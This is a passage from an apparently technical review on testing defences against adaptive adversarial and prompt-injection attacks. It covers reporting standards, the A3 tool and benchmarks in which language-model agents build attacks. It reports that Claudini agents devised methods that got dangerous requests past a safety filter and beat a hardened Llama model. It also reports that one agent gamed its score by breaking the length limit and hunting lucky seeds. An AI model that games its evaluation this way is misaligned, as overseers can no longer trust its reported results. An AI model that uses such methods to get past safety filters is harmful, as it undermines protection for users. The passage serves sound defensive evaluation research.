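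*AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark that supplied those tasks, reports similar difficulty. Handwritten adaptive attacks on three undefended models succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 5.0% for the best fixed template. The researchers conclude that attacks currently lag behind defences. They may be right, but handwritten attacks without an automated search are weak evidence for this. Luna's resistance to an attacker with much more feedback is better evidence that some newer models are hard to attack this way.

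A developer who claims robustness only against attackers with limited access can report results from two tests. One gives the attacker full feedback, to look for weaknesses, and the other gives only the feedback those attackers would really get.

### What a report should state

Readers can apply these checks only if the report gives them enough detail. It should state:

- what the attacker wanted, knew and could see, including each stage's verdicts;
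- whether the attacker could reuse what it had learned (Zhang and colleagues, for example, specify that theirs started afresh for each page and each defence, which a real attacker need not do);
- the perturbation budget and how the tester measured it, with the numbers of steps, restarts and queries;
- the false-positive rate of the whole chain and its accuracy on clean inputs, with a curve showing how these change as the detector's threshold moves;
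- the share of inputs on which any of the attacks beat the whole chain, next to the same figure for the undefended system;
- every kind of attack the tester tried, including those that failed, with their settings.

The developer should also release the code and the exact trained model used in the test. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them.

Readers can't tell how hard a tester searched unless the tester also reports the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that developers kept reusing unsuitable attacks partly because earlier papers had described only the attack that finally worked, not the steps that led to it. They therefore described each of their own attacks from the first hypothesis onwards.

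*APEX* (2026), which describes a defence that intervenes when an agent is about to act, reports one such failure. The researchers tried the automated attack AutoDojo on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it did little better than the original attacks. They explain that they left AutoDojo out of their main adaptive results because it put so little pressure on the defence. Results from this combination of attack and model therefore can't support a claim of robustness.

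They also report how many ordinary tasks each system completed. Under adaptive attack, a rival defence rejected more of the agent's actions, which lowered both the attack success rate and the number of tasks the agent completed. The attack success rate alone would have made that defence look better than it was.

A comparison between defences is fair only if the attacks were equally well adapted to each defence. Carlini gives the example of a new defence that stops 90% of static attacks and an older one that stops 10% of adaptive attacks. The difference of 80 percentage points is meaningless. He wrote in 2018 that this kind of comparison was the most common in the literature.

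### How far can testers automate this?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Pintor and colleagues automated some of the diagnosis with software that can detect a missing gradient or an attack that stopped too early, and can apply standard repairs. They couldn't automate choosing a new loss when the old one leaves out a stage or gets the search stuck, and that choice is often the main difficulty in testing a multi-stage defence.

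Yao and colleagues automated part of that choice in 2021 with a tool called A3. It searches over combinations of three ingredients that people had used in earlier adaptive attacks:

- the attack algorithm and its settings;
- changes to a copy of the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or using BPDA;
- the loss.

A3 first looks for useful changes to the network. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, and repeatedly keeps the best quarter and tests them on more images until one attack remains. It repeats the search on the images that this attack failed to break, and normally ends with a sequence of three attacks.

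On ten of 24 defended models, A3 lowered robust accuracy by between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On five of the best adversarially trained classifiers, the two attacks gave almost the same result. A3 reduced the accuracy of Stutz and colleagues' defence to 26.9%, compared with 31.6% for the attack that the defence's developers had designed by hand. It reduced the accuracy of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" to 3.1%, compared with 0% for Tramèr and colleagues' handmade attack.

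A3's attack on that defence was a weak form of PGD, which worked because it didn't produce the unusually high confidence that the detector flags. An expert might have dismissed such a weak attack without trying it. But A3 can only combine components that people have given it. The published version can run several attacks one after another, independently, but it can't switch between stages within a run, so it couldn't have discovered a cycling attack.

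Language-model agents aren't limited to a fixed list of attack components. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported results for individual agents on AutoAdvExBench, where an attack succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching exercises (75%), but only 13% or 17% of the 51 defences in researchers' original code (the paper gives both figures). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the defences in original code (11) but fewer of the exercises (13).

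The agents worked through four tasks in order. The table shows how many of the 51 defences the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed at each point:

| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard form | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had attacked anything, and 20 of those came at the first task. Much of the difficulty was therefore in ordinary software work, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one programming library. The agents also had trouble designing attacks, and they never found the right repair when a defence obfuscated its gradients. All these scores are from early 2025, not from current agents.

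*Claudini* is more recent, but it covers attacks on language models. Given a library of existing attack methods, its agents wrote new ones, tested them within a fixed amount of computing and used the results to improve the next attempt, usually without human help. One target was a filter model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The best new method got 80% of a set of dangerous requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against MetaSecAlign, the hardened version of Llama 3.3, methods that the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

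Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. Tramèr and colleagues also used only known techniques in 2020, so an agent doesn't need a fundamentally new idea to break a defence. They were right that no single attack suits every defence, but agents can now do at least some of the adapting. The filter experiment covered only one stage, though, and a real attacker's text would also have to make the model behind the filter comply.

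An automated attacker needs supervision. When one *Claudini* agent ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the attack text beyond the permitted limit, searched for lucky random seeds and restarted from its own earlier solutions. Its score on the training example improved greatly, but its results on new examples didn't. When testing a multi-stage defence, the tester should therefore deny the agent access to the scoring code. That code should check for itself that each submitted input stays within the perturbation budget, run the input through the complete defence and use images that the agent has never seen.

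*Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated search should be the minimum requirement for any claim of robustness. A defence that fails has a demonstrated weakness, even if it passed its developers' own tests. If a defence survives, the tester still has to check whether the agent's attack was strong enough, and can begin by planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the agent finds it.
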